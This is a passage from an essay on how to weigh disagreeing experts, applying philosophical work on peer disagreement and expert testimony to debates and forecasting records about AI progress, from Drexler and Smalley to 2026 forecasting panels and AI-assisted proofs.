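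Either man could have been right about the harm and wrong about the chemistry, because whether Drexler frightened children has no bearing on whether assemblers can exist. Smalley's complaint had some merit, as The New Atlantis observed soon afterwards, since Drexler had himself been warning about the dangers for years. Smalley wanted to reassure the public, which may have made him too ready to believe his own objections, but nothing in the exchange suggests that he privately thought assemblers would work. By the test in the first table, this looks like motivated reasoning at most.

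The debate about chemistry made little further progress. Drexler answered the question about water by saying that his machines would need neither enzymes nor solvents, and referred Smalley to a technical book he had published in 1992. Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world". A later critic, Steven Edwards, noted that the book describes a manipulator arm of four million atoms but doesn't specify which atoms or how to assemble them. Ray Kurzweil, on Drexler's side, pointed to experiments in which enzymes had worked outside water. Both points address Smalley's question, and a second round could have taken them up, but the first had ended with the remarks about monsters and children, and Smalley died in October 2005.

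## How to weigh experts who disagree

Drexler and Smalley each knew that a clever, well-informed opponent had thought about molecular assemblers for years and reached the opposite conclusion. Neither became less sure of his main claim, at least in public. Philosophers have argued for the last two decades over whether people in that position should become less sure. Their answers matter to AI experts who disagree and to anyone judging between them.

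### The restaurant bill

Most of this debate concerns epistemic peers, people with equally good evidence and judgement on a question. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives the example of two attentive jurors who have heard the same trial. One is confident that the defendant is guilty and the other that he is innocent, and neither has reason to think that either is better at weighing such evidence.

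David Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, uses a simpler case. You and a friend often eat out, add a 20 per cent tip, split the bill and work out the shares in your heads. You have checked past disagreements with a calculator, and each of you has been right equally often. Tonight you get $43 and she gets $45, and neither of you seems especially tired or alert. Christensen thinks you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

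The equal weight view extends this answer to disagreements between peers in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) divides it into three claims:

- Defeat: a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken.
- Equal weight: that reason is as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right.
- Independence: your reasons for discounting the peer's opinion must not depend on the disagreement itself.

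You could discount your friend's answer because she had drunk more wine than you, but not on the grounds that the answer is $43 and she must have made a mistake, because that assumes you are right.

The simplest approach is for peers to average their confidence, so if one gives a claim 80 per cent and the other gives it 20, both should move to 50. This doesn't mean averaging their answers. If two diners calculate each person's share of a bill as $43 and $45, neither should conclude that it is $44. Even averaging confidence doesn't always work. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97 per cent sure of a dose and asks an equally good colleague, who independently arrives at 96 per cent for the same dose. The doctor should become more confident, but averaging would make her slightly less so.

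Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view by pointing out that rejecting it has an absurd result. Suppose that whenever you and a peer disagree, you think there is a 70 per cent chance that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would conclude that you had been right about 70 times and she about 30. You would then seem to have good evidence that you are the better judge, although nobody had checked any of the answers. A critic who has spent ten years arguing with promoters of AI, and has counted each argument as another promoter's mistake, may have formed a low opinion of promoters in this way, and promoters can form a low opinion of critics in the same way.

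### Two reasons to stand firm

Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose one peer gives a claim 80 per cent, the other gives it 20, and their shared evidence really supports 20. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50, even though one of them read the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports 30 per cent and two careless peers give 70 and 90, they will settle on 80 and think themselves reasonable. Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, is to weigh both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. The person who read the evidence correctly should usually become a little less confident, but should move less than the person who misread it.

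Christensen replies that compromise is the right response to the disagreement but doesn't repair an earlier mistake, so the two careless peers still hold an unreasonable belief after they compromise. This answers the objection, but Kelly's point is still a useful reminder to go back to the evidence. When Lawsen disputed Apple's puzzle results, the two sides could have averaged their confidence in them. Re-examining the puzzles was much better, because it showed that some of them had no solution.

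The steadfast view holds that you can sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. Christensen describes a second dinner at which you work out the shares on paper by two methods, then check them several times on a reliable calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful and says $45. Many people think your confidence in $43 should hardly change. Christensen suggests that this doesn't violate independence. Two people who really check this carefully almost never get different answers, so one of you is probably joking, lying or confused, and you can rule that out more easily for yourself than for your friend.

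Another argument for standing firm appeals to private evidence, such as an insight you can't put into words. The philosopher Richard Feldman answered it with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. You look out a window and see the dean in the middle of the lawn. A friend beside you, with equally good eyesight, sees nobody there. Each of you has a visual experience that the other can't share, so both of you should lose confidence. Private evidence justifies standing firm only if you have some reason to think yours is better than the other person's.

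### Whether promoters and critics are peers

AI companies often have better private evidence. In the days before 20 May 2026, staff at OpenAI knew that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and almost nobody outside did. Those staff were better placed than a sceptical professor to judge whether AI could produce a historic proof. But outsiders can also know more than people at AI companies. In October 2025, Kevin Weil evidently didn't know what "open" meant on Thomas Bloom's website.

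People from different fields are seldom exact peers, but they still shouldn't ignore each other's views. The encyclopedia compares peers to people of equal weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if their weights were equal. Likewise, an engineer and a cognitive scientist who can't tell which of them is better placed to judge a claim should respond to their disagreement much as peers would.

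How far experts who disagree should move toward each other's view also depends on whether they expected to disagree. You may think a friend is as likely as you to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and still be 95 per cent sure that she is wrong if she turns out to deny it. With mental arithmetic, you expect to disagree occasionally, so you would be less sure which of you had made the mistake. Forecasts about AI are more like the arithmetic, since well-informed people regularly disagree about them. The claim that Lean accepted the Riemann proof is more like the claim about warming, because you would not expect well-informed people to disagree about it.

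Elga thinks the equal weight view demands less compromise on large controversies than it seems to. Christensen explains the argument with Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual questions. If Ann sets all of those aside, she has nothing left to judge Beth's reliability by, so she needn't treat Beth as a peer. A promoter and a critic of AI may similarly disagree about what benchmarks measure, whether companies report their results honestly and what counts as understanding. Christensen objects that Ann can still see that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments, which ought to count for something. The objection seems even stronger for AI, where both sides have also made predictions that anyone can check.

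Christensen leans towards compromise. He adds that philosophers were about evenly divided over that view when he wrote, so by his own standards he shouldn't be very confident in it.

### What a judge can learn from an argument between experts

A judge has a different problem, because their own opinion on the technical question is worth little. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert more than another and lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

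Experts' arguments are difficult to use because a novice can't judge the truth of much of what they say. But a novice can often see whether each expert answers the other's points. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one.

In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, a reader with no technical knowledge could see that the researchers conceded Lawsen's point about the unsolvable puzzles but had a good answer to his point about length. A reader who stopped after Lawsen's reply would have thought he had refuted the paper.

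Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may show only that the speaker is a practised debater. Such an answer is even weaker evidence of expertise now that anyone can ask a language model to write a fluent rebuttal in seconds.

### Why ten experts may count as one

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their opinions independently. Suppose each expert endorses 60 per cent of true claims of some kind and 20 per cent of false ones, so one endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If ten experts independently endorse a claim, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine of them are repeating the first, the ratio is still 3.

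| Who endorses the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 | 3% |
| Ten who all rely on one source | 3 | 3% |
| Ten, nine of whom copy the first 80% of the time | About 7 | 6% |
| Two independent experts | 9 | 8% |
| Ten independent experts | About 59,000 | 99.8% |

In the third row, each of the other nine experts repeats the first expert's verdict four times out of five and otherwise judges independently. With that much copying, the ten experts together are weaker evidence than two who work separately.

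Goldman gives the general rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This is true even if Y sometimes disagrees with X. For example, an engineer who agrees with the chief scientist 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the chief scientist is right, adds no evidence by agreeing.

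Experts don't need to work in complete isolation, however. Someone who checks a colleague's reasoning for flaws adds evidence, because they might have found one. The nine mathematicians who rewrote the unit distance disproof all started from OpenAI's argument, but they would probably have noticed a false step. By contrast, the critics who cited Apple's paper in the summer of 2025 without checking the puzzles were all relying on a single source.

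A few experts who judge independently can outweigh a larger group that relies on one source. Suppose three critics independently reject a claim, and each rejection is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Together they count against the claim by a factor of 27. If ten promoters all rely on the same source, and that source favours the claim by a factor of 3, their combined support is still only 3. The same arithmetic would favour three independent promoters over ten critics who had all read the same column.

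Public statements make it harder to count the experts on each side, because they usually collect names from only one. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, signed by many leading researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that he presented the statement as the uniform view of experts when they were deeply divided. The signatures can't show how many researchers disagreed, because the list leaves out both those who disagreed and those who hadn't heard of the statement.

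Surveys include people on both sides, but their samples may not be independent either. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used expert surveys to argue that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini point out that the response rate was 31 per cent and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls. They suspect that many respondents had absorbed the same belief in ever-accelerating technology, so the surveys partly measured how far that belief had spread. This is a good reason to give the surveys less weight, but it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

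### Credentials, interests and past answers

Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since a university or prize committee gives them to people who have mastered what it considers important. They help a judge dismiss people who know nothing about a subject, but they often don't help settle disputes between leading experts. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned about the dangers of AI, and Yann LeCun, who thinks those dangers are overstated, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The award shows that both understand neural networks, but it is much weaker evidence that they can predict what societies will do with them. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

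An expert's interests are a reason to discount their claims, in the way already described. Goldman adds that a whole discipline can share a bias, for instance because its members all compete for the same funding. Agreement among many experts is then less independent than it looks, even if none has copied another.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He observes that a statement only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy.

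Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion became easy to check at the end of 1967. Its failure was evidence for trusting Hubert Dreyfus about the next few years of AI. It was much weaker evidence for Dreyfus's larger claim about what digital machines could never do, because no date could have shown that claim to be wrong. Goldman notes that some questions have so many possible answers that a correct one is unlikely to be luck. Many forecasts about AI have only two possible answers, so a judge needs to see quite a lot of them.

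### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that novices can't use Goldman's five sources to decide which experts to trust. A polished lobbyist may out-argue a real expert. Dissenters can dismiss a consensus as groupthink. Scientists have to rely on each other, and a novice doesn't know the field well enough to tell when they do so too much. Each side accuses the other of financial motives. Experts may also disagree about which past predictions succeeded, as economists and epidemiologists did over Covid lockdowns.

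Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who pronounces on a question in another field. If a brilliant physicist is unreliable about epidemics, a novice trying to choose between two epidemiologists is unlikely to do better. Levy accepts that people use Goldman's tests, but says people on both sides of a dispute use them. They begin with institutions they already trust and extend that trust to whoever those institutions endorse. The tests therefore help those who already trust the right institutions and mislead everyone else. Someone who trusts AI companies will be impressed by a chief scientist's record, and someone who trusts the companies' academic critics by a professor's.

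Levy also answers Goldman's point about track records. He says that when a record is easy to read, people will already have used it to settle the dispute, so the disputes that remain are those in which the tests don't help.

This is true of old disputes like the one over climate change, but people judging claims about AI often have to do so within a week of the claim being made. On 20 November 2026 people could reasonably wonder whether Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and by the next evening dozens of them had compiled his code. An easy test like this is very useful to someone who has to form an opinion before everyone else has run it.

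Promoters and critics of AI also trust some of the same sources. Bastounis and his colleagues found serious discrepancies in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper but still accepted its theorem because Lean had verified it. A judge who relies on Lean is still trusting a source, as Levy would say, but doesn't have to choose a side first.

Finally, evidence can be worth using even if it doesn't settle the dispute. If one expert's better answers have a likelihood ratio of only 2, they should move a judge from 50 to 67 per cent confidence. Levy himself accepts that the tests filter out some unreliable testimony, and that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out.

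His objection is much stronger when there is no foreseeable way to check the answer, such as whether people could permanently control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. On such questions, a judge has little reason to move far from the prior merely because one expert seems more impressive. Levy proposes making the signs of trustworthiness more reliable, much as stock exchanges and trade associations once helped strangers decide whom to do business with. Epoch AI's test of the 68 Erdős conjectures did something similar by giving people an account of successes and failures that didn't come from the companies.

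### Which experts for which claim

"AI expert" covers people who know quite different things. The right one to ask depends on the claim.

| Claim | Who is well placed to judge it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| A model proved this theorem | Mathematicians in that field | How much help the model had |
| A model does this task reliably | People who build or test the model | How the task differs in a real workplace |
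| This test score shows general reasoning | Cognitive scientists | What the newest systems can do |
| AI will make firms more productive | Economists | How quickly the models will improve |
| AI will do this by 2030 | Forecasters with good records | Unpublished results |
| No machine can ever do this | Whoever can state and check the argument for impossibility | Whether the argument's assumptions fit real machines |

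Even experts who seem well qualified can be wrong together. Before METR's first trial of AI coding tools, economists and machine learning experts predicted almost the same large time saving, but the programmers were slower with AI. The agreement between the two fields may not have been independent confirmation, since both groups could have formed their expectations from the same enthusiastic reports. Few of these experts are likely to have had much evidence about experienced programmers working on code they already knew well.

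An expert's conclusion may also rest on a premise from another field. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains from AI over ten years. As Fisher and Severini explain, one of his reasons is that some tasks have no clear measure of success, so models must learn them by copying people and are unlikely to do them better than people. How much a model can learn without a clear measure is a question about machine learning, which the people who train models may be better placed to answer. The proofs of 2026 don't settle that question, because a proof is either correct or not, so a model has a very clear measure of success. An economist is still the person to ask about the effect on wages if Acemoglu is right.

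### Why experts disagree about AI

Two recent studies examined what these experts disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, first posted in December 2025) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's long-interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. They then had the models compare optimists with pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other, and identify the root disagreements, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement.

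The models sorted the disagreements by type. A causal disagreement is about what causes what, and a forecast disagreement is about what will happen. The expected shares below are the shares we would see if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of root disagreement | Extinction and similar risks: found (expected) | Jobs: found (expected) |
|---|---|---|
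| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) |

The guests often mentioned current facts but disagreed about them much less than that suggests. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control superintelligent AI indefinitely, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to develop alongside it, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a catastrophic failure. They therefore disagree mainly about whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

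The method is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample of experts and people don't always state their real reasons. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. The broad pattern is still plausible, and it explains why a new test score often fails to bring the two sides closer. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept the score and still disagree about what it will lead to. A judge would learn more by asking each of them how one step leads to the next, then looking for evidence about the step they dispute.

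Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, reached a related conclusion from the history of the debate between what they call "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the camps disagree less about the technology than about three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

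Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis disagree on the third question. Kurzweil expects exponential progress to continue, while Modis has spent years fitting S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, to technological trends. An S-curve looks much like an exponential one before its midpoint, so both men can explain the same past growth and neither can prove his case from it. Modis has guessed too low at least once. In 2005 he suggested that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent, though he called the estimate notional, and in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new one takes over as each levels off.

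Fisher and Severini say that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. This seems too strong for disputes about capability. A judge can find out whether a model proved a theorem without deciding whether the model is intelligent, and each year's results are some evidence about whether progress is accelerating or stalling. Fisher and Severini are more persuasive when they argue that governments should consult a wider range of experts about the long term. An economic historian may know much more than an AI engineer about how earlier technologies spread or stalled, but would still have to ask the engineer what the latest model can do.

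## How well promoters, critics and forecasters have predicted

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. In arguments about AI, though, people usually quote the other side's most embarrassing prediction and seldom look up anyone's full record.

### Famous mistakes

Promoters often cite Simon Newcomb and Ernest Rutherford. Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in 1903 that nobody was likely to build a useful flying machine with the materials and engines of the day, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in a September 1933 talk, and physicists had a working reactor nine years later. Critics often quote Herbert Simon, who forecast in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

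Rutherford looks less foolish in context. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) points out that he was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam from a new accelerator, which is about as practical a power source as antimatter made at CERN. The 1942 reactor instead used uranium fission, which nobody had discovered in 1933. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. He had good reasons to doubt that proton beams could supply power, but those reasons didn't apply to every method. Simon's forecast covered all kinds of work and had a deadline, so its failure was clear without any argument about what he had meant.

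Lists of such mistakes prove very little, because people choose the entries for being surprising. Suppose scientists have called 1,000 proposed inventions impractical. There are 20 mistakes to choose from if they were wrong 2 per cent of the time, and 400 if they were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Either total is enough for a list of ten good examples, so the list has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It also leaves out correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual motion machines. Finding out how often a group is wrong requires recording its forecasts in advance and counting all of them.

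### Driverless cars

In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous ride-hailing car by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. Critics who called these dates unrealistic were right, but some critics wrongly concluded that driverless cars would never work. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, although California had just barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

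Better forecasts are now available to check. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a panel what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. The share was 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports median forecasts of 20 per cent among experts and 12 per cent among the public.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he assumed the share would roughly double every year, which gives 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 per cent in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland thought experts were paying too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding from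 city to city.

Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in October 2024, so its traffic has grown a little more than threefold in two years. Doubling every year would have meant fourfold growth, and tripling every year would have meant ninefold. Waymo is only part of the market, but so far Mayland's figure looks much more accurate than the experts'.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, provides a much fuller record. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

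Four of those questions were about AI's performance on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
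| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. A judge can use these percentages to work out how far to favour the experts. If the four results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did. But they weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. If we treat the results as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5, which is only a modest reason to trust the experts more about AI tests.

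Unlike AI, climate technology progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made them more accurate only in AI, so someone who looked only at the AI questions could easily mistake their optimism for knowledge.

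Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and a typical one would have ranked around the third percentile of participants.

An overall score can obscure a large error on the question that matters most. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecaster who put the chance of Olympiad gold at 2.3 per cent would score 0.95 on that question, and one who put it at 8.6 per cent would score 0.84. Averaged over 38 questions, that difference is only 0.003.

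Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would still have got all four AI results wrong. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend rule. A promoter or critic who expects a trend to change should therefore have a specific reason.

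The tournament also compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accuracy so far doesn't help in choosing between the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI and the experts' 3 per cent. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

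### The expert panel and the Millennium problems

In June 2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. Forecasts hardly differed between the kinds of expert on this panel, and people from the industry did not forecast much faster progress than economists. Of 408 comparisons between the kinds of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20.

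In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50 per cent by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

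OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*). The Riemann proof followed in November. The panel may therefore have given a 10 per cent chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline.

The panel's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", though, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland had read the rules, so he gave 2027 only 2 per cent. He gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040, well above the median expert. The 2030 question is still open. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for Riemann, and that its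 president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The institute took over seven years after publication to award the prize for the only Millennium problem solved earlier.

The two-year rule only partly excuses the experts. If they had applied it, they would have put the chance for 2027 close to zero, as Mayland did. Their median of 10 per cent suggests that many ignored the rule and were forecasting when AI would find a proof. If so, they were too pessimistic about AI, though an event with a 10 per cent chance does happen one time in ten. They may still get a good score for 2027 because of the rule they overlooked.

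The panel also recorded its members' reasons, and some proved better than others. Members with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. A rival company produced a solution 20 months after his statement. Members with low forecasts mostly ignored Hassabis or dismissed such statements as corporate talk. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was closer to the truth, although he had more interest in exaggerating.

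Some people gave low forecasts because they thought language models could never be creative enough and AI would need entirely new architectures. People with high forecasts expected that better versions of existing models, combined with tools such as Lean and help from mathematicians, would be enough. The high forecasters' view fits what happened with Riemann quite well, but the low forecasters were right that the prize rules would cause a long delay.

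Mathematicians outside the panel were surprised too. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI might together prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November. Tao's statement is consistent with a proof that early, but nobody who relied on it would have expected one in 2026.

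Company leaders have made bolder forecasts than the panel, and their record is mixed. In December 2024 Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores, in March 2026, showed that it hadn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline is still a year away.

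### What the panel meant by 23 per cent

The panel's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance.

Readers objected that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, not how probable each scenario was. The two can differ, just as someone who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The same answer can also reflect very different views of the future. A panellist who is certain that colleagues will split evenly over whether progress was rapid would answer 50 per cent, but so might one who thinks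 there is an even chance that everyone will call it rapid and an even chance that nobody will.

The institute accepted the point and changed its wording, including in the announcement of the panel. The corrected version is that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, which is what the survey measured.

Another objection was that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no option that matched their view. One of the researchers replied that they could still choose "slow" as the nearest match. They could, but the label may have led some respondents to treat those robots as the least they should expect.

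### Timelines that keep moving

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel's survey of April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

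News reports tend to leave out the "if". A person with the median expert's views gives AGI only a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent) of arriving by 2050. The chance is 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065.

One forecast in that survey was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours.

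Forecasts of AI's importance have also risen. The panel rates it on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Over nine months, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in two larger surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

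It is a good sign when forecasters respond to new evidence, but repeated changes in one direction are more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to predict faster progress next year should already predict it now. Even so, a judge can't just subtract another 13 years, because the dates depend heavily on wording. The same researchers who gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration.

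### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to check. Epoch AI and two other groups scored predictions that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most of them had found the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and the group was far more bullish than the general public.

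| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
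| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test results well. Their FrontierMath forecast is a bit less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record to 24 per cent when some of them answered. They were less accurate about the world outside the tests, expecting about three times as much public concern as there was and about half as much revenue.

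Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many people expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. These people underestimated revenue growth, although critics often accuse people like them of believing the hype.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted about as accurately overall as those who expected them later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree less about next year's test scores than about what the scores mean. Someone can correctly predict that a model will pass a test and still think the test has little to do with most people's jobs. If that is how the groups differ, another year of accurate test forecasts won't show which is right about 2030.

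### How far a record carries over

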